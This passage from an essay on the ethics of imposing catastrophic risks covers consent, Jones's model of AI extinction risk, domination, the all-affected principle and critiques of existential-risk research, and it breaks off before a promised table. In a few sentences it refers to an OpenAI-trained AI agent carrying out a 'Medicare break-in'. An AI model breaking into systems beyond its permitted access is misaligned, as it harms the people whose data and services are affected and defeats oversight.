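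No AI company or government could get an answer from all eight billion people, and if one did, someone would certainly refuse. Even one refusal per billion people would mean eight refusals. Hansson points out that requiring each individual's consent would give everyone a veto, so that one person could stop another from driving through their town or heating a house with coal. Häggström, citing a later paper by Hansson, concludes that such a rule would halt the technological progress that has made people richer. But Hansson thinks it is misleading to say that people gave informed consent if they cannot opt out.

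When every option is risky, a veto also imposes risks on other people. A person who blocks a new medicine leaves patients with the disease. If deterrence has been preventing war, a person who vetoed nuclear weapons would impose a greater risk of war on everybody else.

Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they bargained under fair conditions. Hansson objects that nobody has shown what the agreement would be. A cautious bargainer might choose the rule whose worst outcome is least bad, while a bolder one might choose the rule with the best average outcome. If a philosopher assumes that everyone bargains the same way, the choice of rule follows mostly from that assumption rather than from the agreement.

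Häggström replaces individual consent with democratic consent from the whole population. He would want elections in which the risks of AI were a central campaign issue and voters understood them well. In August 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5, he wrote that nothing like this existed. He thinks developers need this consent even if no catastrophe follows, because they expect their products to transform work and society for everyone.

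Later that year, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others made a similar demand in a petition to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially all mental tasks. They wanted the ban to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out how countries might enforce such a ban, possibly for decades. It concedes that the ban would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry, so people who wanted that AI could complain that the ban had been imposed on them.

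Democratic consent avoids paralysis because a majority can overrule a few objectors. But people who are outvoted remain exposed to the risk, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. "Strong" support could also mean 51 per cent or 80. An American election could perhaps authorise OpenAI to take a risk on behalf of Americans, but people in Kenya would have had no vote.

### How much danger is a richer world worth?

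If people did understand the danger and could vote, the size of the risk it would make sense for them to accept would depend on what they would gain. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford University, studies this trade-off with a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones assumes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it brings a fixed chance of human extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep the higher living standard it has reached.

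To compare money with survival, Jones needs a dollar value for life. Economists infer one from how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce small chances of death. For a typical 40-year-old American, that value is about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

He begins with logarithmic utility, which assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether it starts from $4,000 or $40,000. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the model, they should stop using AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, that ratio is 10. The value of life has to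 rise from 6 to 10, which happens when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent.

The recommendation to accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the value of life at which society should stop using the AI falls to 5. The value of life is already 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to know which recommendation applies.

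The answer also changes if people's well-being levels off more quickly as they get richer. Economists describe how quickly it does so with γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people get. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, society should use the AI for only four and a half years. This would raise consumption by 57 per cent at a total risk of 4 per cent.

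In a second version of the model, society faces the whole danger once, when it switches the AI on. The table gives the largest risk of extinction that Jones finds worth taking. In two of the columns, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
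|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, unlimited riches justify only a little more danger than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more danger, because people would then be risking years of life to gain years of life. Promises of medical progress are therefore a better argument for accepting risk than promises of wealth, provided the medicines work and reach the people at risk.

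### The same risk with different gains

Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for much higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But his calculations give everyone the same proportional gain. His logarithmic utility function can be used to calculate what happens if the gains differ. The resulting numbers are illustrative rather than a forecast, and they do not appear in his paper.

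Let *u* be the present value of a person's life in units of utility, with death at zero. Multiplying the person's consumption by *k* adds ln *k*, the natural logarithm of *k*. If the chance of extinction is *p*, the gamble gives an expected utility of (1 − *p*)(*u* + ln *k*), while refusing it gives *u*. The two are equal when

*p* = ln *k* / (*u* + ln *k*).

That is the largest risk worth taking. For an average American, *u* is 6. For someone who consumes a tenth as much, utility is lower by ln 10, or about 2.3, so *u* is about 3.7.

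| Person | Gain in consumption | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Average American | Tenfold | 28% |
| Average American | 20% | 3% |
| Someone a tenth as rich | Tenfold | 38% |
| Someone a tenth as rich | 20% | 5% |

The poorer person would accept more danger than the American for the same gain, but their gains may differ. Suppose that AI makes the American ten times richer and the poorer person only 20 per cent richer, with a 10 per cent chance of killing them both. The American should take the gamble and the poorer person should refuse it. Like the chemical plant's director and the resident next door, they face the same danger but would get different things in return. Häggström reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the risk from AI at between 10 and 25 per cent, and these two people would disagree about the gamble anywhere in that range.

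Sharing the gains could make the risk acceptable to both people. The poorer person, who lives on $4,000 a year, would need about 51 per cent more consumption to accept a 10 per cent risk, a gain of about $2,030 instead of $800. The American, whose consumption has gone from $40,000 to $400,000, could pay the difference of roughly $1,230 to dozens of people and still be much richer than before. Such payments would meet part of Hansson's demand for a fair share, but they would have to be certain before the risk began, because a promise to share the profits later is worth less than the same money now.

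The illustration depends heavily on logarithmic utility. With γ at 2, a tenfold gain would justify only a 13 per cent risk for the American. For someone a tenth as rich, the formula would give a negative value of life, implying that the person would be better off dead. That is absurd, so nobody should use this calibration to work out what risks the world's poor ought to accept.

### What the calculation leaves out

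In Jones's model, the choice is between AI at a given risk and no AI at all. He points out that society might also reduce the risk by spending on AI safety or by waiting. If a ten-year delay would halve the risk, accepting the full risk today is a poor choice even when it is below the limit in his table.

It also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than an event certain to kill 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would judge extinction to be worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers one reason. When parents die, the children they care about may live on, so part of what the parents value survives. Extinction would kill the children too.

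The two-person illustration ignores everyone who is not yet alive. Jones's second model includes future people, but gives them less weight the more it discounts later years. With γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the largest acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, however, the limit rises to 91 per cent, because he then counts the longer lives of a great many future people. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove extinction risk even when that risk is close to negligible, especially if the future counts for nearly as much as the present. Counting future people can therefore make a gamble for wealth much harder to justify and a gamble for longer life much easier to justify.

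Future generations can't vote or accept payment for the danger. Häggström sees merit in arguments about distant generations but considers them an impractical detour, since people alive today have reason enough to object. That reasoning is sensible for extinction within a few years but less convincing for a slower catastrophe, such as warming that does most of its damage after today's decision-makers have died.

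Finally, nobody in the model can refuse the risk. An economist calculates what people would find worthwhile, and an imaginary planner acts on the result. But a car's owner can object if a friend sells it without asking, even at an excellent price that the owner would have accepted. Philosophers who think that domination is wrong in itself would object to the planner for the same reason, even if taking the risk left everyone better off.

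## Who is entitled to a say over a risk that crosses borders?

Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk on people is often wrong because their safety depends for a while on whoever imposes it, even if the gamble succeeds and may leave them better off. One example is Ms Carrion, who cleaned offices at Citigroup in March 2020 and said she would have skipped her shift had she known it might expose her to the coronavirus. She didn't catch it, but she could still complain that her employers had decided how safe she would be without telling her, and had little to fear if they decided badly.

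### Power over another person's safety

Maheshwari and Nyholm take the idea of domination from republican political theory, which defines freedom as not being dominated. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The man is still unfree because the master could decide to interfere at any time.

On this account, imposing a risk on someone dominates them when the imposer has power over their safety, they depend on the imposer, and the power is arbitrary. Someone is dependent if getting away would mean a great loss. A swimmer who distrusts her coach can find another, whereas Ms Carrion might have lost her job. Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will and with impunity. Companies moved their self-driving trials from California to Arizona partly to avoid stricter rules, and nothing in Arizona required them to consult the residents.

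All of this comes in degrees, and the power can be mutual. Two drunk drivers speeding towards each other could each kill the other. Russia and the United States are in much the same position. Austria is exposed to the power of both but could destroy neither.

The account fits climate change less well, because no single person or government decides how hot Bangladesh will be. Maheshwari and Nyholm mean it to cover risks from many people's separate actions, but their main examples all involve an identifiable company or boss.

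Other philosophers explain the wrong differently. Aaron James thinks people have an interest in controlling their own exposure to danger. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying traps in someone's path. The person may never step on one, but she has fewer safe ways to live, and whoever laid them has claimed an authority over her life that he doesn't have. Maria Paola Ferretti looks at how many options a risk takes away. Maheshwari and Nyholm build on these views but find gaps in them. James explains why Ms Carrion should have control over her exposure, but not what is wrong with her boss having it. Oberdiek describes someone who claims authority he lacks, but Ms Carrion's employers really had it. Ferretti counts only options that people have actually lost, so she misses unused power. That last gap matters most for nuclear weapons, because a president who never fires a missile may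 take few options from a farmer in Kenya but could take nearly all of them on any day he chose.

Maheshwari and Nyholm answer three objections. The first is that Ms Carrion's employers already dominated her, so the virus added nothing new. They reply that an employer who controls a worker's hours gains power over another part of her life by also controlling her health. The second is that the account condemns people who throw a frisbee in a park without asking everyone nearby. They concede that this may involve some domination, but say that the benefits of ordinary activities often outweigh it. The third is that republican freedom is an ideal for adults, so the account can't explain what is wrong with endangering babies, such as the twins whose genes the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited in 2018. They accept that risks to children may be wrong for other reasons.

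Defenders of catastrophic technologies can use the reply about the frisbee. If benefits can outweigh domination in a park, a supporter of deterrence can say that peace between the great powers outweighs it too. Maheshwari and Nyholm deny that the benefits outweigh it in Ms Carrion's case, but they don't say how to weigh the two, so their account can't settle whether a risk is permissible. It better explains why compensation isn't enough, since an employer who pays danger money can still do as he likes. Exposed people need some power of their own, such as a part in the decision or a way to contest it and hold the imposer to account.

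### Who depends on whom

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) use the three risk roles to find out where this kind of dependence arises in AI. They adapt a list of relationships from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. In the table, A, B and C are different parties.

| Relationship | Decides | Benefits | Exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | A | B | B | A robotaxi developer and its passengers |
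| Guarantor | A | B | A | Microsoft, which promised to pay users' legal costs if work they made with its AI tools infringed copyright |
| Negative externality | A | A | B | The developer of an AI that designs surgical tools, and the worker who has to 3D-print a flawed design |
| Adjudicatory | A | B | C | A regulator that decides whether companies may run robotaxis on public roads |

In each of these relationships somebody depends on A, but dependence alone is not domination. Robotaxi passengers depend completely on the developer during the ride, but Douglas and colleagues don't think the developer dominates them, because they chose to ride and the developer is accountable to them. A cyclist in the next lane did not choose the risk, and she can influence how the car drives only through traffic law or by campaigning for a ban. If the gravest warnings about AI are right, people who never use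 a chatbot are in the same position as the cyclist.

Douglas and colleagues also argue that duties can stop dependence from turning into domination. A developer of surgical tools, for example, must reduce the risks and answer for bad designs. This is convincing for surgery, where hospitals, regulators and courts can enforce the duty. Without enforcement, people depend on the developer's conscience, as they would on a kind master's. OpenAI could follow its own safety thresholds for years and still dominate the people they protect, because it can change the thresholds.

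### A vote for everyone affected

The emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code contained the rule that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. Political theorists now call a version of this rule the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects is entitled to a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it an influential wording in 1970. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, and then listed its awkward results. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because so much in his country depended on the outcome.

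It is hard to say whom a decision affects. Suppose a government plans to build a nuclear power station near either its eastern or its western border. Which neighbours bear the risk depends on the site it chooses, so nobody can list the voters until the government has decided. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the vote should therefore go to everyone whom the decision could affect. But the government could also spend the money on vaccines for Malawi or on almost anything else, so nearly every decision could affect nearly everyone. Goodin accepted that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He knew this was impractical and wanted institutions that came as close to it as possible.

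Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, thinks Goodin's reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for what people had hoped it would do, which was show where to draw the boundaries of an electorate. On Goodin's reading, there shouldn't be any boundaries. It also doesn't follow that the largest workable electorate is second best, because a worldwide vote might be a bad idea for reasons that count equally against a continental one.

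Giving too many people a vote can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that matters to 1,000 people but on which a million others may also vote. Goodin's answer is that people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. But they would cancel out only roughly. If a million people vote by tossing coins, the yes and no votes will commonly differ by around 1,000, so even if all the affected people voted the same way, they would lose about 16 per cent of the time. Real people don't vote at random, either. Lagerspetz points out that they act on trivial interests, old prejudices and opinions about how their neighbours should live.

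Extinction risks avoid most of these difficulties. If a new AI model might kill everyone, all eight billion people have their lives at stake, whichever way the developer decides. A worldwide electorate would therefore match the group of people who could die, though it would make no sense for a local decision such as where a town puts its bus station. With lesser catastrophes, it is again hard to identify who would be affected, since nobody knows in advance which harvests a nuclear war would ruin.

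Goodin later proposed a more limited scheme, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). States would keep their local business, and a new tier of government above them would handle only matters that cross borders. Everyone affected would have one vote for its representatives. He defends equal votes by arguing that people with little at stake in one matter will have more at stake in another, so their stakes roughly even out. He concedes that they may not even out for a body with a single task, such as a water board. A world authority for AI alone would have the same problem, and one with a wide enough remit to avoid it would need powers that states have shown little willingness to give up.

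In the same collection, Mark Warren tries to defend the principle by narrowing it. Only effects on people's basic ability to develop and govern their own lives would count, and people would get more influence the more a decision affected them. This answers Nozick's counterexample, in which several suitors demand a vote on whom a woman marries. Her choice may upset the suitors, but only her ability to govern her own life is at stake. By this standard, someone whom a foreign war could starve has as strong a claim as anyone to a say in it. Warren adds that this say need not always be a vote, because people can also influence decisions through courts, advocacy groups, protest and public argument.

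### A vote only for those whom a rule binds

Some theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who have to obey a decision. Lagerspetz traces its logic to Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. The principle's practical advantage is that a government usually knows whom its laws bind.

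The principle that people are entitled to a say when a state claims authority over them handles cross-border risk badly. If American missiles set Russian cities on fire and the smoke ruined Kenya's harvest, Kenyans might starve, but they would have no claim under the principle because the United States had not ordered them to do anything. The principle can also give foreigners a say on the wrong matters. American export rules for AI chips bind some foreign companies, so those companies could claim a vote on the rules, but people abroad could not claim a vote on whether anyone should train a dangerous model with the chips. Goodin notes that states already claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting, piracy and terrorism, so the principle would also add a great many foreigners to the electorate.

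Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, rejects both principles as general rules. Candidates for a university post are more affected by the appointment than anyone else, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. Pupils have to follow their teacher's instructions, but they don't get to set the exam. Valentini separates who should decide from how they should decide, and thinks that decision-makers should usually consider people's interests even when those people have no vote. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, is also dissatisfied with both principles. He argues that one can't settle who belongs in an electorate without also settling where its decisions apply and which issues it may decide.

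Their caution is sensible, but it helps the creators of catastrophic risks less than those creators might hope. A university can refuse job candidates a vote because the purpose of an appointment is to find the best teacher, and a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere, whereas people exposed to a global catastrophe have nowhere else to go.

### Is democracy at home enough?

Citizens of nuclear-armed democracies are both affected by nuclear policy and bound by their governments' laws, so they should have a say under either principle, but they have had very little. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that the most fateful decisions an American government could make had largely escaped democratic control. He rejected the usual excuse that nuclear strategy is too technical for ordinary voters, calling it guardianship, after Plato's idea that the wise should rule. Physicists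 can calculate what a warhead would do to a city, but neither they nor generals have special expertise in the moral choice of whether to threaten one city to protect another.

Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons take away a population's ability to check a war by refusing to fight it. A conventional war needs huge numbers of people to fight, while a nuclear war needs a leader and relatively few officers. Scarry also argues that nuclear war bypasses Congress, which has the power to declare war under the US Constitution. In 1974 Richard Nixon reportedly told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead.

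Scarry's conclusion that democracy and nuclear weapons can't coexist is too strong. Congress has paid for the arsenal for eighty years, and voters keep electing presidents who intend to maintain it. In that sense Americans have agreed to have the weapons, though hardly to any particular plan for using them. Their direct attempts to influence policy have had little success. In 1982 voters in nine states approved non-binding calls for the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals, but the Reagan administration rejected the idea.

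Even if American voters gained full control, people abroad would still have no say. Fung and Gray discuss Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask what would change if the American people had backed him. Public support would be a good answer to a Texan who had voted against the plan, but not to a farmer abroad whose fields had flooded and who never had a vote. In the novel, one country sends soldiers to stop the billionaire because it has no peaceful way to make him listen.

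Defenders of nuclear weapons can reply that self-defence doesn't need the other side's permission. Valentini observes that someone may keep an intruder out of her flat without giving him a vote on it, and a country may likewise fight off an invader. This justifies a good deal of force against the invader, but it doesn't justify endangering Kenya, which has invaded nobody. Voters can authorise their government to use only the rights they have themselves. None of them had a right to put Kenyans in danger of famine, so no majority can give the government one. If the danger to bystanders is justified, it must be because deterrence benefits them or because every alternative is worse.

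Valentini, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, felt more wronged by her exclusion from the Brexit referendum than from that year's American presidential election, although she thought the American result would affect her more. Part of her explanation is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas the United States couldn't possibly let the whole world vote for its president, and a country can't wrong people by failing to do the impossible. That is a fair excuse for denying foreigners a vote, but it doesn't excuse a government from considering them when it plans a war, or a company from telling them what it is testing.

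### Bad governments, willing majorities and short deadlines

In practice, giving exposed countries a say usually means giving it to their governments. Eritrea has not held a national election since it became independent in 1993. If an AI developer needed the Eritrean government's permission for something dangerous, the president could sell that permission and keep the money, and both he and the developer would then dominate Eritreans. But excluding such governments would leave their people with no voice and let the countries excluding them decide whose government counts. Eritreans might gain more from being able to sue in the developer's country, or from campaigners there who take up their case, than from giving their government a say. Warren notes that such methods depend on constitutional democracies that protect them.

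A fair worldwide vote could also approve a dangerous technology. In the surveys described earlier, people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, so a global majority could plausibly favour rapid development. The majority, instead of a company, would then decide what risks the outvoted people face. One response is to give more votes to those with more at stake. Suppose 60 of every 100 people each stand to gain a little from a technology, and the other 40 each stand to lose three times as much. The technology passes by 60 to 40 if everyone has one vote, but fails by 120 to 60 if votes are proportional to stakes.

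Angell and Huseby compare this kind of weighting with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power and let them use more of it on the decisions they care about most. No official would then have to measure people's stakes, which Goodin warns people would exaggerate if simply asked. But neither method protects a minority that fears extinction, because everyone's life is equally at stake and the majority may care just as much about the cures it hopes for. Only a limit on what majorities may decide could protect that minority, and it would deny the majority its cures.

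Governments take years to decide how many nuclear warheads to build, which to keep on high alert, and whether ever to strike first. Other people could have a say in these decisions, even though there is no time to consult other countries during a missile's half-hour flight. A first strike is also seldom as urgent as retaliation. Some members of the US Congress have repeatedly introduced bills that would require a declaration of war before a president used nuclear weapons first, but none has passed. Opponents worry that an enemy could exploit the delay, as do some allies that rely on the US to deter attacks on them.

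AI agents also act too fast for anyone to consult others first. But OpenAI did not have to decide within half an hour when it set up the training that led to the Medicare break-in, so it had time to consult.

### Vetoes, seats, lotteries and reasons

| Form of say | Could it stop a risk? | Could it bypass an unrepresentative government? |
|---|---|---|
| A veto for each exposed state | Yes | No |
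| Representatives who vote | Yes, if enough of them agree | Only if people elect them directly |
| A citizens' assembly | Only if those in power agree to follow it | Partly |
| A duty to justify the risk | Only if somebody can reject the justification | Yes, if individuals can challenge it |

Giving each state a veto would be only slightly less paralysing than giving one to each person, because there are more than 190 states. States with a veto would no longer be dominated, but any of them could block a vaccine programme or demand payment for allowing it, which is an arbitrary power over everyone who needs the vaccine. Requiring the agreement of, say, two-thirds of exposed states would reduce this danger, but it could leave up to a third of them exposed against their will.

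Representation depends heavily on how seats are allocated. In the United Nations General Assembly, India and Nauru have one vote each, though India has more than 100,000 times as many people. Allocating seats by population would correct that but leave Nauru with almost no say, even if it were among the countries in most danger.

Dahl suggested another route in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). About a thousand citizens, chosen at random, would study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. They would have time to learn and would not have to win an election. The Global Assembly tried something similar in 2021, when it chose 100 people from around the world by lottery to discuss the climate crisis. It presented their conclusions at that year's UN climate summit, but no government had promised to act on them.

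A random group of 100 people can easily leave out those most at risk. A country of eight million has a thousandth of the world's population, so the chance that the group includes even one of its citizens is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. Organisers could reserve places for highly exposed countries, but they would then have to decide which countries qualify. A dictatorship could also put pressure on any of its citizens who took part.

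A duty to justify is the most modest of the four. Fung and Gray mention rules that require decision-makers to review how their decisions affect other people, which they consider weaker than a vote. A company could meet such a rule by publishing a long, careful report without changing its plans. The duty is much more useful if exposed people can see the evidence and reply to it, and if a court or regulator can reject a poor justification. The company's power is then no longer entirely arbitrary, even though outsiders still can't vote.

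*Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010) gives a historical reason to begin with measures of this kind. States that became democracies first limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable to others, and only later gave everyone the vote. People exposed to foreign risks may wait a very long time for a world parliament, but some of those earlier steps are possible now. OpenAI could not have written to everyone who runs a public website before it sent its agents onto the internet, but it could have justified its safeguards to a regulator with a legal duty to protect foreigners as well as Americans.

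## Does existential-risk research hide who creates the risks?

A regulator trying to protect people from a global catastrophe would first want to know who is likely to cause one. The obvious experts to ask are researchers in existential-risk studies, a small field that examines human extinction, global collapse and how to prevent them. Its best-known centres have been the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The field is influential for its size. A report by the UN Secretary-General took up its ideas, and Boris Johnson, as British prime minister, cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, one of its leading authors.

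Some of the field's sharpest critics have worked at those two centres. They complain that the field blames the wrong culprits, defines catastrophe by the hopes of an unusual group, and depends on billionaires' money. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a researcher with unusual values and billionaire funding could still be right about who is dangerous.

### Error and terror

In *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, Natalie Jones (2023) argues that the field has focused mostly on catastrophes that individuals or small groups might start. "Error" means an accident, such as a modified virus escaping from a laboratory or a programmer giving a superintelligent machine the wrong goals. "Terror" means a deliberate attack. The astronomer Martin Rees, who helped found CSER, wrote about both in his 2003 book *Our Final Century* and predicted that thousands or even millions of people might someday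 be able to make biological weapons. Nick Bostrom worried in 2002 about a "tyrant, terrorist or lunatic" with a doomsday virus. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) keeps the distinction and uses many of Rees's examples.

Natalie Jones accepts that such people are a danger, but objects that this way of sorting risks gives too little attention to the institutions they act within. A technician who lets a virus escape has made an error, but somebody else may have paid for the experiment, put the laboratory in a crowded city and cut its safety budget.

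Whom researchers blame for the risk also affects which remedies they consider. Rees considered whether a police state, though "deeply unpalatable", might be the least bad safeguard against people who misuse biology, and Bostrom later discussed surveillance of everyone on Earth. Neither measure would restrain a government that runs its own weapons laboratory.

Existential-risk research does discuss governments and companies, and Natalie Jones doesn't claim otherwise. Rees's book discusses nuclear weapons at length, and Bostrom's 2002 list includes a repressive world government. From about 2018, other researchers studied how weaknesses in food systems, markets and political institutions could turn a shock into a catastrophe. Karin Kuhlemann complained in 2019 that colleagues preferred risks with "villainous or blundering agents" to slow, messy ones. Rees also co-edited *The Era of Global Risk*,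 which contains Jones's chapter and another on military AI. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an article on pandemics and other existential risks, puts much of the blame on the dogmas of military and political elites.

Her remaining, narrower claim is that researchers who study institutions still seldom ask who gains from a risk and who would suffer most. She supports this with a close reading of about ten well-known works. That is good evidence about the books politicians and journalists are likely to read, but weaker evidence about the whole field, since she doesn't measure how common the omission is.

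### Everyone's small contribution

Her best examples concern climate change. Ord describes it as "the aggregation of small effects from the choices of everyone in the world", and Kuhlemann as the result of people behaving as they normally do. Rees, in a 2018 book, urges developing countries to go straight to cleaner technology but doesn't mention that richer countries have a responsibility to help them. None of these statements is false, but someone who read only Ord's sentence wouldn't guess that the richest tenth of people account for about two-thirds of the warming, as Schöngart and colleagues found.

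One of her examples is weaker. She criticises Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg for calling climate change a "latent" risk, meaning one that people cause unknowingly. As she explains earlier in the chapter, they use that term for burning fossil fuels before scientists understood the effect. They classify burning them today as a "commons" problem, in which people know about the damage and carry on. This classification still leaves out who burns how much, but it doesn't excuse anyone on grounds of ignorance.

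If everyone is responsible in the same way, the natural policy is for everyone to cut emissions. Natalie Jones lists obstacles that this policy misses:

- Foreign investors can use trade and investment agreements to challenge a carbon tax or a refused drilling permit, and a poor government may drop the measure because it can't afford the case.
- By 2018 developing countries were spending more than 10 per cent of their revenues on debt repayments on average, and some spent up to 70 per cent, which left little for sea walls or solar power.
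- Patents have reduced imports of solar technology into countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich states.

Measures that cut emissions can hurt poor people and still count as successes in a model that measures only tonnes of carbon. Reservoirs for hydroelectric dams have driven communities off their land, and turning crops into ethanol for cars has raised food prices. Lithium for electric cars bought in rich countries may come from mines that damage poorer communities in Chile or Bolivia.

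This is a convincing case for including justice in climate policy, but it is much less clear that existential-risk research caused the bad policy. The United States was already resisting a larger share of the burden in the early 1990s, a decade before the field took shape. Natalie Jones's warning is more useful for newer dangers such as engineered viruses and AI, where governments have made fewer commitments and researchers may still affect how governments divide the burden.

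### A few powerful groups

Luke Kemp goes further, arguing in his BBC article "Agents of Doom" that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all come from the same source, which CSER quotes him as calling "secretive, unchecked, power". His book *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) places this claim in a long history of societies he calls Goliaths, in which some people dominate others through wealth, force and rank. The book covers the rise and collapse of more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, according to *'Self-termination is most likely'*, a *Guardian* interview with Kemp (Carrington, 2025). In the interview, which the Burlington Gazette reprints in *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp blames "large, psychopathic corporations and groups", and names the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil-fuel industry.

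There is strong evidence that a few actors control these technologies, but the public's role differs for each. Nine governments have all the nuclear weapons, and consumers don't buy them. A handful of companies train frontier AI models, though hundreds of millions of people use them. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) reports that six countries and one region hold more than three-quarters of fossil-fuel reserves, and that a few investment firms finance much of the deforestation in the Amazon. But drivers and householders burn most of the fuel, and many of them vote against paying more for it. Norway's governments have kept approving new oil and gas fields, even though the country has free elections and low income inequality.

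Secrecy fits some cases better than others. Kemp cites research showing that, from the 1980s, Exxon coordinated an industry effort to discredit climate science and block international policy, while other oil companies suppressed their own findings. Nuclear war plans are secret almost everywhere. AI developers have published much about the dangers of their models, although Australians learned of the Medicare break-in three months late. The label "psychopathic" is harder to test. A company can do great harm because its managers follow ordinary incentives, and calling it a psychopath doesn't identify which incentive to change.

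Kemp thinks people should take hope from the fact that a few actors produce most of the risk, because a few culprits are easier to deal with than eight billion. The treaty that protected the ozone layer is evidence for this. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and an agreement became much easier once the largest, DuPont, supported controls. But DuPont also expected to sell the replacements. Kemp also says that the producers of today's risks have done the most to frustrate attempts to reduce them, so it may be very hard to get them to change even if there are only a few of them.

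Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025) reports that he wants citizens' juries and a global cap on wealth. A cap might weaken oil and technology billionaires, but it would do little about the arsenals of Russia and North Korea, whose leaders' power doesn't come from being rich.

Singh and Vale make a similar complaint about AI in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They say that talk of runaway superintelligence hides the companies and investors behind AI by presenting the technology as if it developed by itself. They also say that such talk draws limited research money away from people whom AI already harms. Their examples of harm are mining, electronic waste, chatbots that replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and autonomous weapons that rich countries use in poorer ones. They compare these harms to an existential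 risk in size and moral importance.

The first two examples describe real harm, but calling it existential blurs the difference between killing many people and killing everyone. Their economic forecast has not held up well so far, since Philippine call centres kept adding jobs for several years after the essay's sources predicted their decline. The charge that existential-risk research hides the companies responsible is weaker for AI than for climate change. Ord ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, so anyone who believes him has an obvious reason to look closely at OpenAI and its competitors.

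### Cults and lone attackers

Kemp's account fits biological weapons poorly. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh infected more than 700 people in Oregon by putting salmonella in salad bars. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, and two years later killed 13 people with nerve gas on the city's underground. Neither group belonged to a military-industrial complex, and neither attacked for profit.

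Kemp's defenders can point out that these groups achieved little. States have run far larger programmes, and the Soviet one employed tens of thousands of people. Governments and companies also develop many of the tools that a small group would need. But the record of failed attacks is less comforting if the tools become cheap. If each person able to start a pandemic had a one-in-ten-million chance of deliberately doing so in any year, the chance that at least one of 1,000 such people did it would be 1 − 0.9999999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.01 per cent a year. With a million such people, it would be about 9.5 per cent. A tax on billionaires would not reduce either number. These inputs are invented, but they show why Rees worried about access.

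Natalie Jones wants work on justice to complement measures against individual misuse, whereas Kemp tells his interviewers that a few groups produce nearly all the danger. The example of Aum Shinrikyo is consistent with Jones's view, but Kemp would have to treat it as an exception.

### Would new leaders behave differently?

Another reply is that rivalry creates the danger, whoever is in charge. The historian Michael Bess writes in the *Introduction* (Bess, 2022) to *Planet in Peril* that nuclear weapons will remain an existential threat as long as nations compete for power and dominance. If so, putting a peace-loving citizens' jury in charge instead of a general might not change which weapons a country builds.

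A simple model shows when this is true. Two countries each decide whether to build a dangerous technology. The invented scores below show how well one country's people or leaders do in each outcome (higher is better).

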